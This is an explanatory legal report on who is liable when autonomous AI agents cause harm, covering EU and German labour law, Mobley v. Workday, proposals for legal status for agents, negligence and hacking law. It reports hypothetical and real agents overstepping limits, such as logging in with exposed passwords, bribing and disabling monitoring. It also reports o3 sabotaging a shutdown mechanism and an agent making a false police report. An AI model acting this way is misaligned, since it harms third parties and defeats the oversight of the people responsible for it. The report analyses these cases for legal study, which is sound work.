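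The Platform Work Directive is stricter but protects fewer people. It applies to companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that organise people's work and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account. If a delivery app told an AI agent to reduce late deliveries and the agent suspended 40 couriers' accounts by itself, the app would be in breach even if all 40 had been late every day. The couriers would not need to show that anyone had intended or foreseen the suspensions.

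A courier can ask for an explanation and for human review, and the company running the app must answer a review request within two weeks. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. The Directive also prohibits automated systems from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

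Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the Directive. Couriers in a country that missed the deadline must rely on the GDPR and existing national law for now. The Directive would not protect a supermarket's warehouse workers even after transposition, because the supermarket is not a platform. If an agent suspended 40 of them overnight, the supermarket could try to rely on the exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Directive does not offer the couriers' app.

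### A German works council

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the council must agree before the employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. An office agent that handles everyone's email could record who answers slowly, so the employer would normally need the council's agreement to introduce it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

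This power depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that objected to staff using ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer had no access to the accounts' data and so couldn't use it to monitor staff.

Since 2021 the Act has also explicitly mentioned AI. The employer must inform the council in good time of plans to use AI in work processes, and the council may bring in an expert to assess them at the employer's expense. The council's rights over guidelines for selecting staff apply even if an AI system writes the guidelines. In companies with more than 20 eligible voters, the employer also needs the council's consent for each appointment and must show it the rejected applications too. The council might therefore have noticed the 270 rejections before the two new engineers started work.

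German law makes it hard for an agent to dismiss anyone. The employer must consult the works council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The Civil Code also requires a signed paper notice and expressly excludes electronic form, so a dismissal emailed by an agent would have no effect.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

Discrimination law is easier to apply to an AI agent's autonomous misbehaviour than most law, because much of it does not depend on intent. In *Dekker* (1990), about a Dutch training centre that refused to hire a pregnant woman, the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it.

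Suppose 120 of the engineering company's 300 applicants were women, and the agent gave six of its 30 interviews to women. It chose 5% of the women and 13.3% of the men, so a woman's chance of an interview was 0.375 times a man's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. EU law has no fixed threshold, but a court could presume discrimination from these figures, and the company would then have to justify how the agent selected people.

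Rejected applicants will find it difficult to get the figures. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose any information may count against it. Each of the 270 rejected applicants has only a rejection email, which doesn't show how the agent treated the other 299.

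Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. Its effect may be smaller than that suggests, because an applicant must still prove discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which supplies recruitment systems to employers, and that every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its screening tools were trained on biased data and disadvantaged Black, older and disabled applicants.

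Workday answered that it only sold software and that federal discrimination law did not cover it. The statutes' definition of an employer covers both a "person" with enough employees and "any agent" of that person. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

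The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable.

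The 2024 order also limits the principle. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either, because neither product is involved in choosing whom to hire.

Mobley lost several claims. His argument that Workday was an employment agency failed because Workday didn't find candidates for employers. His intentional discrimination claim failed because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday wanted a discriminatory result, and awareness of such a result is not enough. His main surviving claim was disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

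In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday objected that employers used its tools differently and that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) held that whether the AI system disadvantaged older applicants was a question common to all of them. Plausible allegations were enough at that stage, and Workday could later challenge the decision with evidence.

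Workday then argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. The judge rejected this argument in March 2026, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law as Workday does, according to HR Dive, so the question may come up again on appeal. In June the judge also allowed claims under California law, including those by people who live in other states, because they alleged that Workday ran the screening from California. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports the judge's view that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law, even if the employer itself would not be.

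More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group and opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This could seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case on causation, though comparing rejection rates would be more informative than listing individual experiences. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

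The plaintiffs can now expect less government support. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, backed Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory.

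### What the ruling lends to the quasi-employee view

The "agent" in *Mobley* is Workday, the company. The judge did not hold that the software was anyone's agent, or that it had done anything wrong itself. One sentence in her 2024 order could suggest otherwise, because it compares delegating work to "an automated agent" with delegating it to a human. She made that comparison to reject the idea that Workday could avoid liability by using software instead of people to screen CVs.

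Her reasoning still helps those who compare agents to employees. She looked at the function the employer had handed over and treated how it was performed as irrelevant, which is close to Ayres and Balkin's position. She was also willing to read a statute broadly to avoid a gap in liability.

However, the ruling does not support vicarious liability for software. The quasi-employee view makes the deployer liable for what its agent does, whereas Mobley seeks to hold the vendor liable for what its own product did. Agency law normally depends on the principal's control, but Judge Lin noted that Workday's customers were not alleged to have tight control over Workday, and she treated this as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. Because disparate impact requires no intent, she did not have to decide whether a program can have intent.

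The test of delegated functions could cover the vendor of a general office agent, even if the vendor never meant to do recruitment work, because the engineering company's agent, unlike an email program, chose whom to reject. The vendor could reply that nobody had delegated hiring to it, since the HR manager only asked for a tidy inbox. The laboratory that trained the underlying model is further removed from the hiring and would probably compare itself to the maker of the spreadsheet.

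*Mobley* is of little use outside discrimination law. The trust that spent €30,000 after the cleaning company's agent invented a reference could cite it in an American court for the general principle that a business can't avoid responsibility by giving a task to software. But the ruling rests on statutes that expressly cover "any agent" of an employer, and the ordinary law of deceit has no such provision.

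## Proposals to give agents a legal category of their own

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge avoided a gap in liability by extending employers' duties to another company. The rules on products, services and critical infrastructure also impose duties only on people and organisations. Some legal scholars doubt that duties on people and organisations will be enough once agents make many decisions, and they propose rules that apply to the agent itself.

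### Why duties on people may not be enough

When an AI agent replaces an employee, no one doing the work has to fear dismissal or prison. O'Keefe and colleagues attribute this problem to a legal system that "always aims its commands at human beings". They argue that companies can now create actors that have considerable power but no legal duties.

This would matter less if companies could fully control their agents, but an agent may get around even a careful wedding planner's limits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a legal system in which only Walmart can be held liable when one of its employees murders people. Walmart can't watch every employee all day, but the employee could choose not to commit the murders. Similarly, a company that had to check everything its agent did would lose most of the benefit of having one.

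The comparison works only if a sanction can change what software does. Arbel and colleagues argue that it can, even if the software has no feelings, because an agent that pursues a goal will change course when a sanction makes one route less effective. If a fine would take money the agent needs for its task, a capable agent that knows about the fine should avoid the conduct that would trigger it. This is plausible for an agent that manages a budget for a year, but less so for one that a company deletes after a few days, because that agent has almost nothing to lose.

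Kolt notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the most advanced AI models, already refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. But both laws put the resulting duties on developers.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would make an AI agent a "legal actor". The law would attribute the agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it any rights. A legal person has both. Rights and duties do not always go together, since a small child has many rights and few duties. The clearest historical case of duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention only to reject as a model.

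Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a better precedent in Spain, where some entities without legal personality still have duties. For example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. But the tax can be paid out of the inheritance, whereas an AI agent has no assets of its own.

The duties would therefore have to work mainly through the people behind the agent. Developers would design it to refuse illegal orders and carry out lawful ones by legal means. A law-following refund agent would have left the last 60 requests until the finance manager returned from leave.

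O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce this. A court could treat the use of an agent that was not law-following as careless in itself. A legislature could let victims recover pure economic loss if the agent acted unlawfully, which would help the merchants in the refund case. If an agent tricked someone into a bad contract, that person could cancel it. O'Keefe and colleagues would also require government agents in sensitive roles to be tested before deployment, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. They are less sure what to require of private companies in advance, but one option is to make developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

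Such an agent would often have to decide what the law requires. It could predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss the risk that automatic compliance would give full force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply so strictly. They also describe an agent that refuses a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman, because it has learned that men commit more violent crime.

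The law may not need to give an agent duties of its own to hold others liable for its conduct. A Rhode Island bill of 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, would make some developers strictly liable for certain harms if an adult human who acted as the model did would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The bill would not give the model any legal status. However, legal actorship would remove one obstacle to vicarious liability, because an agent with duties of its own could commit a wrong for which its employer would be liable.

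### A register of agents

A victim also has to find out whose agent caused the harm. The barn's owner might see two million requests arrive from unfamiliar addresses and never learn that a wedding planner's agent sent them.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that markets rely on systems for identifying people, such as birth registration and driving licences. AI agents have no equivalent. One solution is to register every agent and link it to a person or company responsible for it. Anyone harmed by an agent could then use its registration number to find that person or company.

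*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, in which agents would be registered as legal objects, each linked to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's actions against them as the agent worked. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

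Registration helps someone harmed by an agent find the right defendant, but it doesn't decide whether that defendant has to pay. If the planner had taken reasonable care, the barn's owner could still lose. A register also works only if agents use their own identities. The refund agent logged in as the finance manager, so the marketplace's records might have shown a human employee approving the refunds.

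### Which agent did it

A harder problem is identifying which agent was responsible, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with a story set in 2030. A user lets an agent built on Claude improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends several cheaper agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one or more of the agents used default passwords to get onto a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the Claude agent that approved the connection.

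Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean linking an agent's conduct to a human, which a good register could do. Punishing the agent itself requires "thick" identity, which means working out which pieces of software pursue the same goals and so count as one agent.

They explain why with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. But if the twins are happy as long as either succeeds, punishing only Betty wouldn't deter them either, because Anna could carry on for both. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

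The 17 copies raise the same question, since they might share one goal or each pursue only its own part of the task. An agent can also change gradually until its model, instructions and memories are all different. Researchers can't yet reliably determine an agent's goals from its internal workings, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

In experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when researchers told it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". The other models tested did not show this difference, so the result is only weak evidence that some models distinguish themselves from the computer they run on.

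### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own it and put their names on a public register, but AI agents would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If it harmed someone, the victim could sue it and collect from its assets.

A digital certificate would identify the A-corp in every transaction. The agent in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and a bank could check those permissions before making a payment. The A-corp would be responsible for anything an agent did with the certificate, even if one of the agent's copies had acted without approval.

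Nobody would need to decide in advance which copies counted as one agent. The agent in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it would have a reason to share full control only with agents with the same goals. An A-corp that shared control too freely would waste its resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that responds to fines and damages.

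The market in this prediction doesn't exist yet, but parts of the legal framework do. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions, and would require businesses to check an agent's credentials much as banks check their customers' identities.

The proposal suits contracts better than break-ins. Under its rules, an agent's act legally counts as an A-corp's only if the agent uses that A-corp's certificate. This protects the A-corp from impostors, but an agent may not need a certificate to get into a system. The refund agent used someone else's login, and OpenAI's agent needed no password to run commands on the Medicare portal. Arbel and colleagues want penalties for agents that present false credentials, but investigators would still have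 to find the A-corp behind an agent that presented no credentials.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

In a resolution of February 2017, before today's agents existed, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually creating a legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register where people could look up the fund linked to a particular robot.

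In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal, and the Commission never turned it into legislation. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 thought legal personality unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for harm caused by AI. Parliament itself reached the same conclusion in October 2020, and the AI Act does not create such a status. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) reports that Idaho and Utah have gone further and declared by statute that AI is not a legal person.

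### Classifying agents by degree

Ning and Ding think classifying AI systems as either tools or persons is too crude. They would score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical presence, social relationships and thinking. Systems with little social role, such as factory robots and diagnostic software, would stay under a stricter form of product liability. Those who make and deploy companion robots and AI tutors would owe additional duties of care. Systems that scored "deep" on all four could receive limited legal personality. Regulators would reassess a system after a major update or a long period of use.

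This approach accounts for changes in an agent after its sale, but it doesn't measure how much harm the agent can do. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had no body and hardly any social role, so it would probably fall into the lowest category, alongside factory robots. A software-only system could apparently never reach the highest category, however capable it became.

Ning and Ding would give companion robots, which fall in the middle category, some protection against arbitrary deactivation. This may help the people who depend on the robots, but it could make a dangerous system harder to switch off.

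### Whether companies could hide behind their agents

The best-known objection to legal personality for AI comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to avoid responsibility. Ning and Ding call this danger "responsibility laundering".

Something similar has happened with ordinary organisations. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up with its own legal personality, ran out of money in 1985 and left large debts. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the member states were not liable for those debts.

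After paying the bribe, the cleaning company's sales agent had €3,000 of its €5,000 budget left. If it had been an A-corp with no other assets, the schools trust could have recovered at most €3,000 of its €30,000 loss from it. An employer of a human salesperson might have had to pay the full amount. The threat of a €30,000 judgment would also do little to deter an A-corp with only €3,000 to lose.

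One reply is to require every artificial person to hold enough assets or insurance to pay for likely harm. The amount is hard to choose. The sales agent caused a loss six times its budget, and an agent with no budget could do far more damage by breaking into a hospital's computers.

Another reply is to keep humans liable as well. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, courts could hold owners personally liable if they gave an A-corp too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it to conceal fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongs they ordered, and the A-corp would not shield people who negligently created a harmful system. Otherwise, owners would risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly because it would encourage people to register their agents, and partly because making someone pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented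 deters nothing. The second reason doesn't account for compensation, since the trust needs its €30,000 whether or not the cleaning company could have stopped the agent.

The objection is much weaker against O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, because their legal actor doesn't need to own anything and its duties would add to those of developers and deployers. An A-corp could work similarly if its owners remained fully liable alongside it, and Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. But owners would then have much less reason to set up an A-corp voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require A-corps from the start.

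## What has to be proved when nobody intended the harm

No legislature has yet created A-corps, so people harmed by an AI agent have to rely on existing legal claims. Depending on the claim, they must prove that a product was defective, a business was careless, the agent was doing its employer's work, or somebody had a criminal state of mind.

Suppose a furniture shop in Ohio has 40 sofas stuck at a freight company's depot. On Tuesday the owner tells an AI agent to get them delivered before the weekend. The agent emails the freight company twice and gets no answer. It then finds a dispatcher's username and password in a spreadsheet the freight company left on a public web page, logs in to the booking system, and moves the sofas ahead of 11 other customers' goods. The freight company notices on Friday. It pays security consultants $30,000 and refunds $18,000 to customers whose deliveries were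 late.

A vendor built the agent on an AI laboratory's model. The shop owner knew nothing about the password, and neither the vendor nor the laboratory had designed the agent to look for one.

The freight company's records show only a login by its own dispatcher, but the company can trace the sofas to the shop. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California could sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez also imagines an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own money. Nobody has documented such an agent, but its victims might have no one to sue under any legal theory.

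### A defect in the design

In most American states, the freight company would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the login. One such design is software outside the model that blocks every password except those the shop owner had entered. The freight company would need evidence of what such a block costs, whether other agents have one and how much useful work it would prevent. It would not have to explain why the model used the password.

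The vendor could answer that agents routinely handle passwords, and that software can't always tell a password the owner pasted into a document from one a stranger left online. It could also argue that an online agent is a service rather than a product. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive's presumptions would make the defect easier to prove, but the freight company couldn't use them because only natural persons can claim under it.

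### Carelessness and foreseeability

The freight company could also sue the shop, the vendor and the laboratory for negligence. A court would consider foreseeability twice. It would first ask whether a reasonable business would have foreseen a high enough probability of harm, the P in Learned Hand's formula, to take a precaution. If the business was careless, the court would then ask whether this harm was close enough to the foreseeable risk.

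At the first stage the shop has a good defence, because an owner with no warning might never imagine that an agent would use a stranger's login. The vendor is in a weaker position because the danger is now public knowledge, and a company that sells agents should know about it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services.

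At the second stage, the victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver had a seizure and crashed into roadworks in New York State. The car hit a worker, who was badly burned by boiling enamel from a kettle. The contractor had failed to protect the site properly, and the state's highest court held that a jury could find it liable, because a car entering the site was foreseeable even if the seizure and the enamel were not.

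The harm must still result from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives the example of a hunter who hands a child a loaded shotgun. She drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Similarly, if the vendor's only mistake was to let the agent spend too much on the shop's credit card, the freight company would probably lose. But if the mistake was to leave the agent's logins unrestricted, the break-in is the kind of harm that restricting them should have prevented.

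Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in show what kind of evidence matters. LASST, a public-interest law group, alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says LASST's suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

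In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had been able to disable monitoring. The disclosure can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but it may support Bonta's request for a court order to change the company's practices.

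OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a reasonable laboratory would foresee a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

If everyone was careful, as in the wedding planner's case, the victim can't prove negligence, however much evidence is available. For this reason, Hawthorne questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm caused by AI agents.

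### Who or what came in between

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later event was so independent or unexpected that a court treats it as the real cause. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. At least four things could come between the laboratory's work and the freight company's loss.

When a person freely chooses to do something harmful, the choice can break the chain of causation. Courts are unlikely to treat an AI agent's decision the same way, because they generally regard software as an instrument of the people who use it.

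The shop owner's instruction also came after the laboratory and the vendor had finished their work. The vendor's customers make requests like it every day, so it was foreseeable and probably wouldn't break the chain of causation. The vendor would have a much better argument that the chain was broken if the owner had told the agent to use any password it could find.

An attacker might also have hidden an instruction in a web page telling the agent to log in. A third party's crime often counts as a superseding cause. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, it doesn't if the defendant was negligent because that crime was likely. A vendor that failed to protect its agent against hidden instructions couldn't avoid liability by blaming the person who wrote them.

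Finally, the freight company had left the password on a public page. In Ohio this would reduce its damages. If a jury blamed it for 40% of the loss, it could recover at most $28,800 of its $48,000, and if the jury blamed it for more than half, it would get nothing. Maryland, Virginia and a few other places still generally bar a negligence claim if the victim was at fault at all.

### If a clerk had used the password

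If a human clerk at the shop had used the password to speed up the delivery, the shop would probably be liable even if it had supervised the clerk carefully. The clerk would have been serving the shop's business, so the login would fall within the scope of employment.

The clerk might have committed trespass to chattels, which means intentionally interfering with someone else's belongings and causing harm. The clerk need only have meant to use the booking system, and a mistaken belief that the freight company allowed it would be no excuse. To prove its case, the freight company would need only the server records, proof of whom the clerk worked for and evidence of the harm.

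Holding someone liable for an AI agent's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's, would be the easiest of the four claims to prove, but existing law doesn't clearly allow it because software can't commit a legal wrong. One solution is to judge the agent's conduct as if a human had done it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that judges and jurors might struggle with this comparison when an agent does something that would be very hard for a person. Logging in with a stranger's password doesn't raise this problem, because people often do it and courts know how to classify it.

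### Intent in American hacking law

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. The original 1984 law said "knowingly", but Congress changed this to "intentionally" in 1986, partly to protect people who open someone else's files by accident.

The shop owner intended to get some sofas delivered, and the vendor's engineers intended to sell a useful agent. Prosecutors could not charge the agent, even if its log contained the words "this password belongs to somebody else, but it is the fastest way", because the Act applies only to people and organisations. An organisation's intent normally has to come from the people who work for it, and nobody at the shop, the vendor or the laboratory meant to enter the booking system.

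The Act can apply when a program does the breaking in. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread to thousands of computers, partly by guessing passwords. He argued that he hadn't meant to damage anything, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. Unlike the shop owner, who had only asked for a delivery, Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers.

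Prosecutors can also charge a person who deliberately uses someone or something else to commit a crime. At a Senate hearing in September, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network. In that case the attacker had the intent, so the model's involvement posed no particular legal difficulty.

A court may treat a company that avoids learning the truth as if it knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that "willful blindness" requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A vendor might come close to meeting that standard if it had watched agents use stray passwords in half its tests and then told staff to stop reading the logs, but not if it had merely tested too little.

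Victims of hacking can sue for compensation under the same Act, but they usually must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The freight company's consultants alone cost more than that. But the company can sue only someone who violated the Act, so it would have to prove the same intent a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. The Act also excludes claims for negligent design or manufacture of software, which rules out the most obvious argument against the vendor.

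Stanciuc reported Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody may be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The warning seems right for the hacking statute. It is too broad for negligence, because the freight company has a plausible argument against the vendor, though that argument might still fail if the vendor was careful or the court refused to compensate purely financial loss.

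Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, argues more optimistically that prosecutors and victims already have the laws they need. In one of Baker's examples, an AI system hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. Many states could treat this as criminally negligent homicide if someone's carelessness was serious enough. But there is no similar general offence of carelessly letting software log in to a freight company's computer.

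### Paul Ohm at the Senate

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used against AI companies. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles", as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

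Ohm also said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws and some other criminal laws. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the hacking statute so that people could sue the developers and deployers of agents that carry out cyberattacks. He also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when such an attack leads to serious physical injury or death.

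His two positions are consistent because courts can adapt the idea of reasonable care to agents without Congress, but they can't easily remove the word "intentionally" from a statute. His strict liability proposal would help a patient injured when an agent disabled a hospital's computers, but not the freight company, which would depend on the new right to sue.

### The White House's case for existing law

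The Trump administration accepts that AI companies should pay for harm but sees little need for new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". Stanciuc reports that he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws work better than new rules.

A reasonable argument for this is that a regulator has to decide in advance which safeguards an agent needs, while a company that expects to pay for harm can choose the cheapest effective safeguard itself. But this works only if victims can win their cases. If companies like the freight company won one case in ten, the vendor would expect to pay $4,800 for each $48,000 loss and would have little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing it. Bessent's statement describes strict liability better than current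 American law, under which a careful creator may owe nothing.

The administration has also relied on promises and orders. On 29 September AI executives signed a White House commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent police a false tip about a murder, the White House told AI companies to report such incidents and help repair the damage. Kahn (2026) describes this instruction in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* as the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on the laboratories. If a laboratory obeyed an order to help with repairs, the order could be worth more to the freight company than a lawsuit, but it doesn't obviously give the company a claim against a laboratory that refuses.

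### What the proposed laws would change

The main repairs differ in how much they would remove from a victim's burden of proof.

| Law or proposal | What the freight company would no longer have to prove | What it would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316, in force | Nothing, but defendants lose one argument | Every element of its claim |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | That the developer intended the break-in | That the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and at least should have known the agent could hack |
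| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | That the developer was careless | That the agent caused the loss |
| Draft Senate bill with a duty of care | Probably, that the AI company owed it a duty | Carelessness, causation and loss |
| OpenAI's call for federal safety rules | Nothing directly | Every element, though a broken rule could be evidence of carelessness |

AB 316 removes the least, because it bars only the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The section it added to California's Civil Code, 1714.46, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a California case, the vendor could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using a stranger's password, which is almost the same as the barred defence.

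Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. The bill would amend the hacking statute and apply different tests to operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. This test probably wouldn't cover the shop owner, who knew nothing. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

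This bill's test for developers is close to negligence, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence. By contrast, Hawley pushed for strict developer liability at the hearing, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The bill's main benefit to the freight company might be a federal claim for financial loss, which would avoid a dispute over whether the vendor owed a duty to a stranger.

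The bill's criminal penalties are harder to justify, because people could go to prison for not knowing something they should have known. American law occasionally allows this. In 1994 a worker in Alaska pierced a fuel pipeline with a digger, and oil ran into a river. The supervisor, Edward Hanousek, was at home, but he received six months in prison for negligence under the Clean Water Act, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999. However, Hanousek's duties were fairly clear, while AI companies still disagree about which safeguards against hacking are reasonable.

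Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act draft would help victims more because reasonable care would be no defence. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the freight company is a third party. The vendor would then have to concentrate its defence on causation, and would probably point to the spreadsheet containing the password.

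Some supporters of strict liability think courts could impose it without a new statute. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits tort law's existing category of ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, and must not be in common use. An office agent in a furniture shop would probably fail both conditions.

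A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for disasters, such as a model causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Victims would not have to prove a defect or negligence, but the freight company's $48,000 loss would be far too small to qualify.

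Strict liability also has drawbacks. Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. For example, an AI company that had to pay for every mistake a furniture shop's agent made might prefer to arrange the deliveries itself so that it could control the agent.

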